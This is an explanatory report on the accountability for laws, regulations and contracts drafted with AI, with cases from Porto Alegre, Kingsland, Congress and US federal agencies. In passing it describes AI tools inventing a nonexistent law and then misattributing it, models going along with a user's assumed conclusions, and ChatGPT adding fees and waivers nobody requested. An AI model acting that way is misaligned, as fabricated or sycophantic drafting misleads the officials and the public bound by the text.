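# Who answers for laws, contracts and treaties drafted by AI

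## How binding texts are written and where AI comes in

Laws, regulations, contracts and treaties bind people through their wording. Since about 2023, some of the people who draft them have given part of the work to large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. These AI systems learn from very large amounts of text and generate new text in response to instructions. Legislators use them on bills, agencies on regulations, and lawyers on contracts. When a clause written by an LLM turns out to be wrong or slanted after it has become binding, the people it binds will want to know who answers for it.

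In this report, the drafter is whoever or whatever produces the wording of a legal text before its adoption. The adopter is the person or body whose act makes the text binding. This may be a legislature, an agency, a contracting party or a state. A bill binds nobody until the legislature passes it, and then it binds everybody regardless of who drafted it.

### From instruction to interpretation

All four kinds of text go through roughly the same six steps, but the people who carry out each step differ. The columns for bills and regulations describe practice in the United States, where most known AI drafting has taken place.

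| Step | Bill | Regulation | Contract | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A legislator, a governor or an interest group asks for a law | Agency leaders, acting under a statute, ask for a rule | A client or manager describes the deal | A government gives its delegation a mandate |
| Drafting | Legislative staff, professional drafters or outside groups | Agency lawyers and specialists | Lawyers for one side, usually from a template | Delegations, a secretariat or an expert body |
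| Review | The drafting office and committees | Agency lawyers, the White House's regulatory office, and the public through comments | The other side's lawyers, if it has any | Other delegations and their ministries at home |
| Adoption | The legislature votes and the governor or president signs | The agency issues the final rule | The parties agree, usually by signing | States sign and, in most cases, later ratify |
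| Publication | The official statute books | The Federal Register | Usually none | The United Nations treaty register |
| Interpretation | Agencies and courts | The agency and courts | The parties, then a court or arbitrator | The states, then courts or tribunals |

Review differs most from one column to the next. In South Dakota, lawyers at the Legislative Research Council check every proposal before it reaches the session's list of bills, according to Hult (2026) in *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern*. The US House has its own drafting office, and AI-drafted bills are adding to its workload, according to Stan (2026) in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*. A federal agency normally has to publish a notice of proposed rulemaking, which contains the draft rule and a preamble with the reasons for it, then take public comments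 and answer the significant ones. A court can strike down the rule if the agency skips these steps. Congress has no such general duty and can pass a statute without giving reasons.

A contract may have only one outside reader before signature, the other party's lawyer, who has no reason to point out a mistake that helps their client. Many consumers click "agree" on terms that nobody reviewed on their behalf. Treaties have many readers but are hard to correct, since an amendment needs the consent of other states. Courts and tribunals that interpret a treaty may also consult its preparatory works (the drafts, debates and negotiating records), so the drafting process can affect how the treaty is interpreted long after signature.

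AI can be used at any of these steps. The advocacy group Public Citizen lists possible uses in rulemaking, without endorsing any of them: choosing subjects for new rules, drafting rules and preambles, finding patterns in data and responding to comments. Abroad, much of the use is in work that supports the binding text. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes software in the Italian Senate that groups similar amendments, and a New Zealand trial in which AI produced first drafts of clause-by-clause explanatory notes. Such notes are not legally binding, but courts in some countries read them when a clause is unclear.

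Review, instruction and drafting can also happen in a single step. The reviewer guide for *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) describes a spreadsheet system for cutting US federal regulations, in which each section of a regulation has its own row. Staff mark what should be removed by filling in yellow cells. If their change fits none of the examples, they explain it in a yellow cell "as you would to a co-worker", and an LLM works it into the draft of the proposed rule. Edits in any other cell don't reach the draft. A civil servant's comment on the old rule is therefore also the prompt (the instruction and material a user gives a language model) for the new one.

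### Ghostwriting before AI

Lawmakers relied on other people's words long before AI. Legal experts told NPR in *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026) that staff often draft the text of bills, and that interest groups and industry lobbyists frequently supply proposals that lawmakers adopt whole or with few changes. Kent Roe, a South Dakota representative who runs all his bill drafts through Grok, told Hult, "I think it's safe to say there are no original ideas," and said lawmakers have long taken language from other states and from drafts that industry or political groups pitch to them.

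Some of this borrowing is open and respectable. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs much of American business, began as a model text by two private expert bodies, and every state has enacted at least most of it. States also enact model bills from advocacy groups and companies, with less publicity. Text moves between bills often enough that researchers study it with software. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, examined how policy spreads from bill to bill as part of its computational analysis of state AI legislation. Banks trade derivatives under a standard agreement from their trade association. The 1969 treaty that sets the rules for treaties began as draft articles by a United Nations commission of lawyers.

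Legislators often do not write the text they enact, so AI drafting cannot be faulted on that ground alone without condemning a good part of existing law. But a lobbyist has a known client and can explain what paragraph (c) is for. Text from another state has usually been in force somewhere, and courts there may already have ruled on it. A new clause from a chatbot has no known client, no one to explain it and no legal history, unless the person who prompted it supplies them.

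### How a language model produces a draft

An LLM builds a draft piece by piece. It calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, based on the prompt and the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the draft is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's internal numbers, which developers adjust during training until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of human writing. They then train it further to follow instructions. A model whose training text included thousands of leases will produce text that closely resembles a lease when asked for one.

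A model usually chooses its words partly by chance. Suppose a user asks for a tenancy clause without saying how much notice the landlord must give, and the model assigns (to use invented numbers) 60% to "30 days", 25% to "60 days" and 15% to "14 days". Two people who send the identical prompt will then get the same notice period with a probability of 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445, so their drafts will differ on this point more often than not. An operator can reduce the randomness so that the model nearly always chooses the most likely word. That makes drafts more repeatable, but it also gives a 30-day period to nearly everyone who forgot to specify one. Drafts also vary because of earlier messages in the conversation, standing instructions from the vendor, or updates to the model.

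Roe's remedy is to ask the model ten times and trust the result if nine answers are close. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, gives agencies similar advice because variation across answers can reveal uncertainty that a single answer would hide. This is a sensible check for random errors, but it will not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

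A hallucination is false content, such as an invented citation, presented as fact in a model's output. Hallucinations occur because training rewards likely text, and a statute number can look likely without belonging to any statute. John McCullough, who heads South Dakota's Legislative Research Council, told Hult that he asked an AI tool an obscure legislative question and the answer cited a South Dakota law that did not exist. When McCullough objected, the tool produced an apology and attributed the law to North Dakota, where it did not exist either. Tools that look up real documents before answering can do better, and models have improved quickly, but Ascher thinks some inaccuracy may persist.

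Ascher also warns that models tend to go along with the user. A prompt that assumes a conclusion will probably produce a draft that supports it, and premises that a user introduces early can become unquestioned assumptions later in the conversation. Reviewers cannot detect this from the finished text alone, so Ascher wants them to see the prompts as well.

Another part of the problem is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Ascher suspects that the polish and confident tone of LLM text encourage it. He infers this from the character of the tools, and his essay reports no experiment to support it. Still, it seems especially plausible for legal text, where a disastrous clause can read exactly like a sound one.

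### Four senses of "responsible"

People who argue about who is responsible for an AI-drafted text are often using the word differently. It can mean having written the text, having to explain it, having to pay for the harm it does, or having the power to correct it. One invented clause is enough to pull these apart:

> The Contractor shall restore refrigeration within 72 hours of notice.

A hospital has told its law firm that its vaccines spoil after 12 hours without cooling. A junior lawyer at the firm asks an LLM for a refrigerator maintenance contract and leaves that figure out of the prompt. The LLM's draft gives the contractor 72 hours to respond to a breakdown. Nobody notices, and the hospital's director signs. One weekend the refrigerators fail. The contractor arrives 60 hours later, within the contract's limit, and the vaccines are ruined.

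A model produced the figure in answer to the junior lawyer's prompt, and whether that makes the lawyer its author is open to argument. The director has to explain the clause to the hospital's board. The hospital pays for the vaccines, unless it can show that the law firm was negligent and recover the money from the firm. The hospital cannot correct the clause alone, because the contractor must agree to any amendment and may well want a higher fee in return.

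Suppose a council aide used the model to draft a city ordinance on landlords of cold-storage buildings, and the same 72 hours appeared in it. The member who sponsored the ordinance would face the questions, and only the full council could amend it. Legislators in the United States generally have immunity from personal lawsuits over their votes, so the loss would probably stay with whoever owned the vaccines. The council would be responsible for explaining and correcting the ordinance, but quite possibly not for paying for the loss.

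Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that the aim should be systems people can audit, with someone accountable for "who did what, when". In the hospital's case that would mean keeping the prompt, because without it no one could tell whether the junior lawyer omitted the 12 hours or the model failed to use them.

### How common AI drafting is

The available figures mostly count people who use AI at work, which is a much larger group than people who draft law with it.

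The longest-running American figures come from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the association that serves state legislatures and their staff. Clark (2024), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by State Legislatures*, presented NCSL's early results in April 2024. Staff from at least 8 states said they were using AI tools, and staff from at least 20 said they were considering it. Clark listed citations, writing, talking points and summaries of bill reports as uses for ChatGPT. Separate slides on bill drafting gave three examples, all the work of individual sponsors.

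In the 2024 survey, 20% of the legislative staff who responded said they were using AI, and 42% said their offices were considering it, according to Marchel Hoff (2025) in *Iowa Legislature used AI program for 2025 session*. Clark told Marchel Hoff that the uses were research, legislative tracking, analysis and "early bill drafting", without giving a separate number for each. By the 2025 survey, the share of staff using AI had reached 44%, while the share of offices with a formal policy had risen only from 20% to 23.5%, according to McNally in *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter of the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation.

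The 44% figure probably understates AI use and greatly overstates AI drafting. Clark pointed out that it covers only people "willing to admit that they're using this". *AI Regulation and AI Government Use* (Canada, 2025), a presentation for NCSL, noted that vendors were adding generative AI to programs that legislative staff already had, so some people may use it without counting themselves as users. But a staff member who asks Copilot to shorten an email counts as an AI user, just like one who asks it to draft a criminal statute.

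The known everyday uses of AI are mostly research and summarising. Idaho's Legislative Services Office issued staff guidance in April 2026 whose worked example is a summary of health funding for a budget committee. At the fifth step, staff leave ChatGPT and finish by hand. According to McNally, the guide also considers AI suitable for drafting. In Kansas, Startland News' *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026) found legislators using chatbots for summaries and quick data searches. Several blamed the pace of work, as the state House voted on 113 bills over two days in February. The NCSL survey covers staff, but legislators use AI in their own ways. One South Dakota legislator whom Hult interviewed had asked Grok for first drafts of bills and could not recall which ones.

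One survey does separate drafting from other uses of AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world association of parliaments, collected answers from 115 parliaments or chambers for its 2024 report. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) reports that 29% used AI for something, 20% used it for transcribing proceedings, and 3%, or three or four institutions, used it for drafting bills and managing amendments. Another 27% or so were planning such uses. The answers cover institutional use, and Bar-Siman-Tov notes that they may miss members who quietly use ChatGPT on their own. That helps to explain the gap between 3% of parliaments and 44% of American legislative staff. The survey also predates two years of rapid improvement in the models, so the current figure is likely higher.

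US federal agencies keep official inventories of their AI uses, and these are growing fast. On 14 April 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that collects them, published 3,611 AI use cases from 56 agencies, of which 1,818 were in use or on trial. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a rise of 105%, from 1,757 the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports a rise of 69%, which implies a 2024 total of more than 2,100. Brookings also cautions that agencies report on themselves and that some offices are unsure what to report.

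Even a better count would not give the number of AI-drafted rules. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies may report twenty common uses collectively, and one of these is "generating first drafts of documents, briefing, or communication materials". Summarising long reports is a separate item, but draft regulations and draft press releases fall under the same one, unless the agency classes the use as high-impact or chooses to list it individually. The Treasury did individually list a tool that Ascher describes as able to identify regulations for repeal and draft regulatory documents. The US International Trade Commission, which deals with trade disputes, may be more typical. The entry for first drafts in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) says only that the agency uses Microsoft 365 Copilot for this purpose and has between 1 and 100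 users.

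## Laws, ordinances and regulations known to have been drafted with AI

No official register lists the laws that AI helped to write. Cases have become known because a sponsor announced one, an office made a mistake, a source leaked a plan or a reporter investigated. In the autumn of 2026, the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to more than 120 local governments, asking for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. Some refused, citing legal privilege, many were still searching when he published, a handful sent screenshots, and one city manager sent everything. Hsieh's article *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (Transformer, 2026) points out that few officials have volunteered that AI helped them write a law that passed. The known cases therefore probably over-represent enthusiasts and people whose mistakes drew attention, and leave out drafters who used AI carefully and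 kept quiet about it.

### Porto Alegre's water meters

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, wanted to stop the municipal water department, DMAE, from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He asked DMAE for help and got no reply, according to To Vima's *The city that's trying to replace politicians with computers*. So he gave ChatGPT a 49-word prompt. It requested a municipal law that banned the charge and originated with the legislature, not the executive, according to Scottish Legal News' *Brazil*. About 15 seconds later he had a complete draft with a written justification.

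Rosário had settled the main policy before he typed anything, and the model put it into words. But the model also added a provision nobody had asked for, which gave the department 30 days to replace a stolen meter and excused the owner from water bills until it did. Rosário liked the waiver and kept it "even though it wasn't mine", he said in remarks translated in Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). The waiver shifts money from a public utility to its customers.

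Rosário put the bill to the council under his own name on 7 June. *Projeto de Lei Complementar* (Rosário, 2023) argues that the department is responsible for the security of the meters. According to an Associated Press report carried by the Jamaica Gleaner (2023), he presented the bill to his 35 colleagues "without making a single change". The city's own papers contradict the many retellings that go further and say ChatGPT wrote the whole law.

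A document from the Porto Alegre city council (Câmara Municipal) shows the AI text alongside a revision by the council's drafting office. Rosário had already submitted a second AI-written version, with the justification shortened to fit a character limit. On 23 June the office reported that it had corrected the spelling and brought the text into line with good legislative technique. It turned ChatGPT's free-standing law into a new article, 20-A, of the city's 1987 statute on water and sewage services. It also changed who is protected from the charge, from the "owner of the property" to the "user of the service".

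Silicon UK's *Brazilian City Passes Law Drafted By ChatGPT* describes the office's changes as minor. Most were, but the last one looks more important. A tenant who pays for water is a user of the service but not the owner, so on a plain reading only the human version helps that tenant. The Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre (2023) settled the final text in October, which also lets the department charge for a new meter if it can prove that the user was negligent in protecting the old one.

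All 36 council members voted for the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar Nº 993* (2023), and the mayor signed it on 23 November. Rosário revealed ChatGPT's role only after the signing. He told the Associated Press that if he had revealed it earlier, "the proposal certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote", and that residents would have lost a good law for a bad reason. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, learned of it when Rosário bragged on social media, according to The Independent. Sossmeier first called it a "dangerous precedent", while conceding that no rule forbade it, and later said that "unfortunately or fortunately" it was going to be a trend.

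Rosário's defence is awkward because he expected his colleagues to treat the text differently if they knew its origin, which is usually a reason to tell them. But he did answer for the law in the sense that he explained it, and he gave interviews freely. The cost falls on DMAE, which the new article makes fully responsible for installing replacement meters.

### Sponsors who announced it

In early 2023 Barry Finegold, a state senator in Massachusetts, introduced a bill to regulate AI models such as ChatGPT, and its title credited ChatGPT with helping to draft it. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), by the Belgrade legal philosophers Rabanos and Spaić, quotes a clause under which any errors "should not be attributed to the language model but rather to its human authors". A joint committee included the bill in a hearing in July 2023 and folded it into a new bill at the end of the year.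 The paper records no vote on the new bill.

The errors clause would have had little legal effect even if it had passed. The phrase "its human authors" could mean Finegold, his staff or every legislator who voted yes, and the clause gave a person harmed by an error no claim and no right to a correction. But it did put the duty to explain on people, in writing and before any vote. Finegold meant the bill as a demonstration. He told MLex, a regulatory news service, that he expected AI drafting to spread "especially in legislatures where they don't have staff", and he compared it to the move from typewriters to word processors. According to Rabanos and Spaić, he also wanted watermarks on anything ChatGPT generates.

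Other sponsors disclosed their use of AI in the same year. Ted Lieu, a California congressman, had ChatGPT write a resolution expressing support for Congress's focus on AI. He called it the first federal legislation ever written by AI, according to McQue in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* The resolution was not binding, so an error in it would have had little effect beyond embarrassing Lieu. Ro Khanna, another California congressman, said he had used ChatGPT for portions of a federal bill. In New York, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel disclosed that an AI model had researched and drafted a bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements, NPR reports. The research may matter more than the drafting, because a model that helps find the problem has some influence over what the legislature is asked to fix.

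Alexander Kolodin, a Republican in the Arizona House, used ChatGPT to draft part of a state law on political deepfakes, which are fabricated audio or video of people doing or saying things they never did. He found the technical part hard, so he asked ChatGPT to define a deepfake, and he wrote the protections for satire and similar speech himself. Governor Katie Hobbs signed the law in May 2024, and Kolodin described his use of ChatGPT to The Guardian that month. The law lets candidates and other Arizonans ask a court to declare that a recording is a fake.

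The definition may be only a few lines of the bill, but it decides which recordings the Arizona law covers, so counting the words the model wrote would badly understate the model's part in the law. If the definition is too narrow, a candidate with a real grievance has no case, and if it is too broad, only the satire exception protects legitimate recordings.

Two South Dakota legislators were also open about using AI on bills in 2026, but both bills failed. Representative John Hughes, a lawyer who does not usually deal with the details of property tax, told the House Taxation Committee that Grok had turned his first draft, for a new class of taxable property, into something that fitted the state's tax framework. Hult reports that he was "astounded" by the result. The committee rejected the bill that morning. It then advanced a property valuation bill by Scott Odenbach, who said he had used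 a little AI, "but maybe not enough", and "probably should have" put the bill through an AI "constitutional stress test". His bill later became part of a compromise package that failed in the state Senate. Most bills fail, so these failures do not show that AI made the bills worse.

Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, used AI earlier in the process. She told McQue that she had asked language models how other states protect the data they hold. The answers led her to a California law. She contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, about it and introduced a Vermont bill based on it. The models influenced which state's law she looked at first, but the wording had a human source, a record in another state and an outside organisation that could discuss it. Most of the worries about clauses written by chatbots therefore apply only weakly here.

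### Anna Paulina Luna's amendment

In the best-known case in the US Congress, critics noticed in June 2026 that Claude had generated the summary of an amendment by Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican. Luna denied that AI had helped write the amendment itself. She said of the summary, "Not a shocker. Most staff use it," and later added that she had asked her staff to double-check, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*.

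Wilkins (2026) goes further in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*, writing that Luna's office used Claude to write language for the annual defence bill and accidentally pasted the chatbot's advice into the public record. If so, Claude helped draft proposed law, which Luna denies. The stray chatbot text is good evidence that Claude was used for the summary containing it, but weak evidence that Claude was used for the amendment. Luna's distinction between the two therefore stands unless drafts or chat logs contradict it.

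That defence is limited, though. The summary isn't binding, but a busy member may well read it instead of the amendment and vote based on it. If the summary is wrong, it can mislead members even when the amendment is sound.

According to The Next Web, Politico found no case of the House or Senate voting on a bill written entirely by AI. That standard would also exclude the Arizona deepfake law, because AI wrote only part of it. Four congressional staffers told Politico that using AI in drafting is becoming routine in the House. One said that people who do it tend not to talk about it because it still feels taboo.

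### Kingsland, Georgia

Kingsland is a city of about 20,000 people near the Georgia coast. Lee Spell has managed it since 2014, and he often does work that a larger city would give to an in-house lawyer or a communications officer. He sent Hsieh all 1,974 ChatGPT sessions, which date from November 2023 to September 2026. They all came from a free account, which usually lacks OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models. No other public record shows AI drafting of local law in such detail.

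Late in 2025 Spell began hearing talk of a data centre. Kingsland had no rules for one, so he found some that officials had proposed in DeKalb County, in the Atlanta area. On 23 December he pasted them into ChatGPT and wrote, "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia." ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. According to Transformer, ChatGPT wrote and edited most of what became the ordinance, including the preamble, the water and noise standards and the rules on testing generators.

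The rules looked like the work of a planning department. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) lists a special permit for major data centres, a 500-foot setback from residential zones (300 feet in some cases), a 100-foot buffer next to non-industrial land, and separate noise limits for day and night. The council passed the rules on 9 March 2026 by 3 votes to 0, with one member absent. Before the vote, one member praised the work and said, "I don't know who put it together." Spell had submitted the rules, and nobody told the council that they had been drafted with ChatGPT.

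The defects came out over the following months. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026), which retells much of Hsieh's investigation, describes three:

- The ordinance confined large data centres to light and "heavy industrial" zones, but Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district. The term may have come over from DeKalb's rules.
- It gave the city manager power to waive the requirement for closed-loop cooling, which reuses water. Spell, in other words, submitted a text that enlarged his own office's discretion.
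- The council held no public hearing first, although Georgia law requires one before zoning decisions. Spell maintains that this ordinance may not have needed one.

Eleven days after the vote, businessman Kirk Tovey asked the city to rezone land for an industrial park open to data centres. The whole site covered nearly 700 acres. In April Spell met Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, an environmental group, and learned about the hearing problem. That day, while writing her a follow-up email, he asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law".

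*Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (The Current GA, 2026) reports that Tovey withdrew the request after objections, including one from the commander of the nearby naval submarine base, and that Spell recommended a moratorium. A city notice proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days and included Spell's apology for an "unintentional procedural oversight". The council later rescinded the ordinance, according to Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026).

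DeKalb County never adopted the rules that Kingsland had borrowed. Its commissioners had been discussing them since July 2025 and voted them down unanimously on 23 June 2026, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026). Kingsland had enacted its adaptation while DeKalb was still debating the proposal. Cities copied each other's drafts long before ChatGPT, but adapting one used to take a lawyer days, which gave someone a chance to ask whether the source was any good.

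The missing hearing was a human failure, and would have been a problem even if Spell had typed the ordinance himself. The reference to a zone that did not exist is a better example of a drafting fault, because checking the text against the city's zoning map would have caught it.

Other Kingsland texts took even less effort. For an ordinance on backflow (dirty water running back into the public supply), ChatGPT offered to turn Spell's draft into a full ordinance, then to add a resolution setting fees, then to write a guide for staff. Spell answered "yes" each time. Two weeks later the city approved the package almost unchanged. The city's water superintendent told Hsieh that the package's $25 annual registration fee should have been a one-time charge. ChatGPT had offered the fee resolution unprompted, much as it had offered Rosário a billing waiver.

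According to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), the city also passed an anti-discrimination policy four days after ChatGPT wrote it from a single prompt, changing only the contact details. Spell says that a human reviews every ordinance and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. Some of the sessions lasted three minutes, but Spell could have studied the drafts outside ChatGPT. Any review that took place missed a reference to a zoning district that does not exist and a fee that the official in charge of water considers wrong.

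Spell publicly answered for the data centre ordinance, and the council corrected it. The city's notice, as News4JAX reported it, did not mention how the text was drafted. Residents could not read about ChatGPT's part in it until late November, and then only because Spell handed over logs that other officials had withheld.

Without logs, it is hard to settle whether AI drafted a text. In September 2026 Dana Barrett, a commissioner in Fulton County, Georgia, said that AI had written all or part of four items on the commission's agenda, including a revision of the ethics code. Barrett's evidence came from GPTZero, software that estimates whether a text is machine-written. Commissioner Marvin Arrington Jr., who had submitted three of the items, replied that Barrett "mistakes a software-generated probability for proof", according to WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at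 odds* (2026). Arrington is right that the estimate isn't proof, because such detectors rely partly on how predictable the wording is, and legal boilerplate is predictable no matter who writes it. The items may have been drafted with AI, but the evidence is too weak to count them as known cases.

### US federal agencies

The largest American plan is to use Google Gemini to write regulations at the US Department of Transportation (DOT). In December 2025 more than 100 DOT staff watched a demonstration of the department's version of Gemini. One attendee told ProPublica, which revealed the plan in January 2026, that the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Staff would do the rest, which one employee took to mean proofreading.

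The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed some keywords into Gemini and got back a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

That makes the figure of 80% to 90% hard to interpret. A preamble is often many times longer than the rule it explains, so Gemini could produce most of the words even if people wrote every binding line. If Gemini wrote the binding lines too, the same percentage would mean a much bigger transfer of work. The figure is also second-hand and comes from a sales pitch to colleagues.

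Leaving the preamble to a model carries a legal risk. Judges read the reasons in a preamble when somebody sues, though the presenter reportedly dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". In 1983 the Supreme Court threw out a DOT decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because the department had not adequately explained the decision. Academics told ProPublica that relying too heavily on AI could violate the requirement of reasoned decision-making. A challenger would have an obvious argument against a rule if Gemini had written the reasons for it after officials chose it.

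Gregory Zerzan, DOT's general counsel, cared mostly about speed. He wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," he told a meeting, according to notes that ProPublica reviewed. "We want good enough." Mike Horton, formerly the department's acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to giving rulemaking to "a high school intern". Staff would have to catch Gemini's mistakes in rules on aircraft and gas pipelines, but the department has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since President Trump returned to office, and more than 100 of those who left were attorneys.

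The plan's progress is less clear. A staff member briefed on the matter said that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule. That rule was still unpublished in January 2026, so it was not yet binding. Zerzan called DOT the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica they knew of no plan to draft rules this way at other agencies. One of them described the talk as "very much a marketing thing".

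The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led in early 2025, proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. "Writing is automated," it read, and attorneys would edit the program's drafts. According to the Post, the presentation said the tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation at the housing department and done all of the deregulatory drafting at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Those are DOGE's own figures, and a "decision" here means a recommendation inside an agency. Repealing a regulation normally requires the same public notice and comment as making one.

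In July 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia ordered all state agencies to use software from a start-up, Vulcan Technologies, to scan regulations and guidance for ways to streamline them. He aimed to cut regulation by a third. The order was for AI to review existing rules, although Vulcan's product can also propose new text. McQue lists the US Department of Education among the company's users, but Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, denied that in a comment under McQue's article. McQue found no regulation anywhere that limits the use of AI to write laws. Maggy Krell, a California assembly member, hopes to introduce limits in her state through a constitutional amendment.

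### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has announced the most ambitious programme of any country. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build an AI system for the whole life of a law. The system would link federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services in one database, track the laws' effects daily and suggest amendments. The government expected it to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%.

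These are all plans. The announcement did not attribute any issued law to the system, and the 70% is a forecast about speed that doesn't predict the laws' quality. To count as a case of AI drafting, the programme would need at least one identified decree or statute, with some account of what the system wrote and what officials changed.

The political setting in the United Arab Emirates also differs from that of the American cases. The Federal National Council is largely advisory, and the rulers and the cabinet hold the real lawmaking power. The government that runs the AI system would also be the main reviewer of its drafts and would adopt the laws. In Kingsland, a council member could at least have asked who wrote the ordinance and voted against it.

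In the table, "disclosure" means when people outside the drafter's own office learned of the AI's part.

| Text | AI's share | Disclosure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porto Alegre water-meter law, 2023 | First draft, justification and billing waiver, later revised by council staff | After the mayor signed | In force since November 2023 |
| Massachusetts AI bill, 2023 | Help with the draft | In the bill's own text | Folded into another bill, with no vote recorded |
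| New York rental-agreement bill, 2023 | Research and drafting | By the sponsor | Introduced |
| Arizona deepfake law, 2024 | The definition of a deepfake | By the sponsor, to the press | Signed in May 2024 |
| South Dakota bill on a new property class, 2026 | Reworking of the sponsor's first draft | To the committee, before its vote | Rejected |
| Luna's amendment in Congress, 2026 | The summary; she denies any use in the amendment | After critics noticed | Public criticism |
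| Kingsland data centre ordinance, 2026 | Most of the text, adapted from DeKalb County's proposal | After the vote, through chat logs | Passed 3–0, then rescinded |
| Kingsland backflow package | Full ordinance, fee resolution and staff guide | After approval, through chat logs | Approved almost unchanged, with a disputed fee |
| Federal Aviation Administration rule | Unknown | By a staff source | Unpublished in January 2026 |
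| United Arab Emirates programme | Drafting and amendments planned | By the government, in advance | No law credited to it at launch |

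## Three views of who should answer

In most of the known cases, somebody answered for the text once its origin came out. Rosário defended his water-meter law in interviews, and Spell answered publicly for Kingsland's data centre ordinance. People who work on lawmaking disagree about whether that is enough. Some think it is, because a law belongs to whoever adopts it. Others hold that people must make certain decisions themselves, even when an official is willing to take the blame for a machine's version. Still others want a record that traces each clause to the user, the model and the company that supplies the model, so that an outsider can find out what went wrong.

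Few people hold only one of these positions. Maggy Krell, who wants constitutional limits on AI in California's lawmaking, also wrote a 2025 statute that treats AI as something its makers and users must answer for.

### The adopter alone answers

Norma Torres, a member of Congress from California, said that members and their staff are responsible for the bills they introduce, and that this "cannot be outsourced to a chatbot", according to The Next Web. If she is right, AI drafting raises no new question about who answers. The member who introduces a bill vouches for it, and the legislature that passes it makes it law, whether a staff lawyer, a lobbyist or Claude wrote it.

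Existing practice supports Torres. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, point out that AI entered lawmaking without any change of procedure, since a single legislator or assistant can use it on a bill. Lobbyists were already helping lawmakers write long and intricate statutes. Agencies also delegate, frequently hiring contractors to read and summarise public comments on draft rules because they receive so many, according to a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. On that account, AI changes the scale and speed of the delegation.

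The view also rules out blaming the AI. Krell's statute, Assembly Bill 316, applies when someone sues over harm that AI allegedly caused. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI cannot argue that it caused the harm autonomously, as the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) explains. Labour unions supported the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*. The statute will rarely apply to legislators, because they have immunity, but it rests on the same idea as Torres's remark and Finegold's clause about errors, that people cannot escape responsibility by saying the AI did it.

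Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a reason to welcome the tool as well as tolerate it. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) starts from the failings of the people who run governments now. Officials get tired, forget things, favour facts that confirm what they already believe, and judge people differently by race and sex. Groups often make these faults worse. The paper cites research in which judges' sentences varied with the defendant's race, and figures showing that decisions on disability benefits differ markedly from one official to the next. Machine learning might do better. By one estimate, an algorithm for bail decisions could reduce jailing by up to 42% with no change in crime. By another, an algorithm that chose which sites to inspect could raise the number of water polluters caught by as much as 600%.

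So Coglianese and Lai judge a tool by whether it does better than the people who do the job today. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the same comparison more bluntly to McQue. He said that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation, "and so AI might be an improvement on some of them".

This is the right comparison, but the evidence fits drafting badly. Coglianese and Lai were writing in April 2022, before ChatGPT, and their best results come from algorithms that predict events, such as bail algorithms that predict whether a defendant will offend. Researchers can check some of those predictions later and count the mistakes, but they can't count the mistakes in a zoning ordinance that way.

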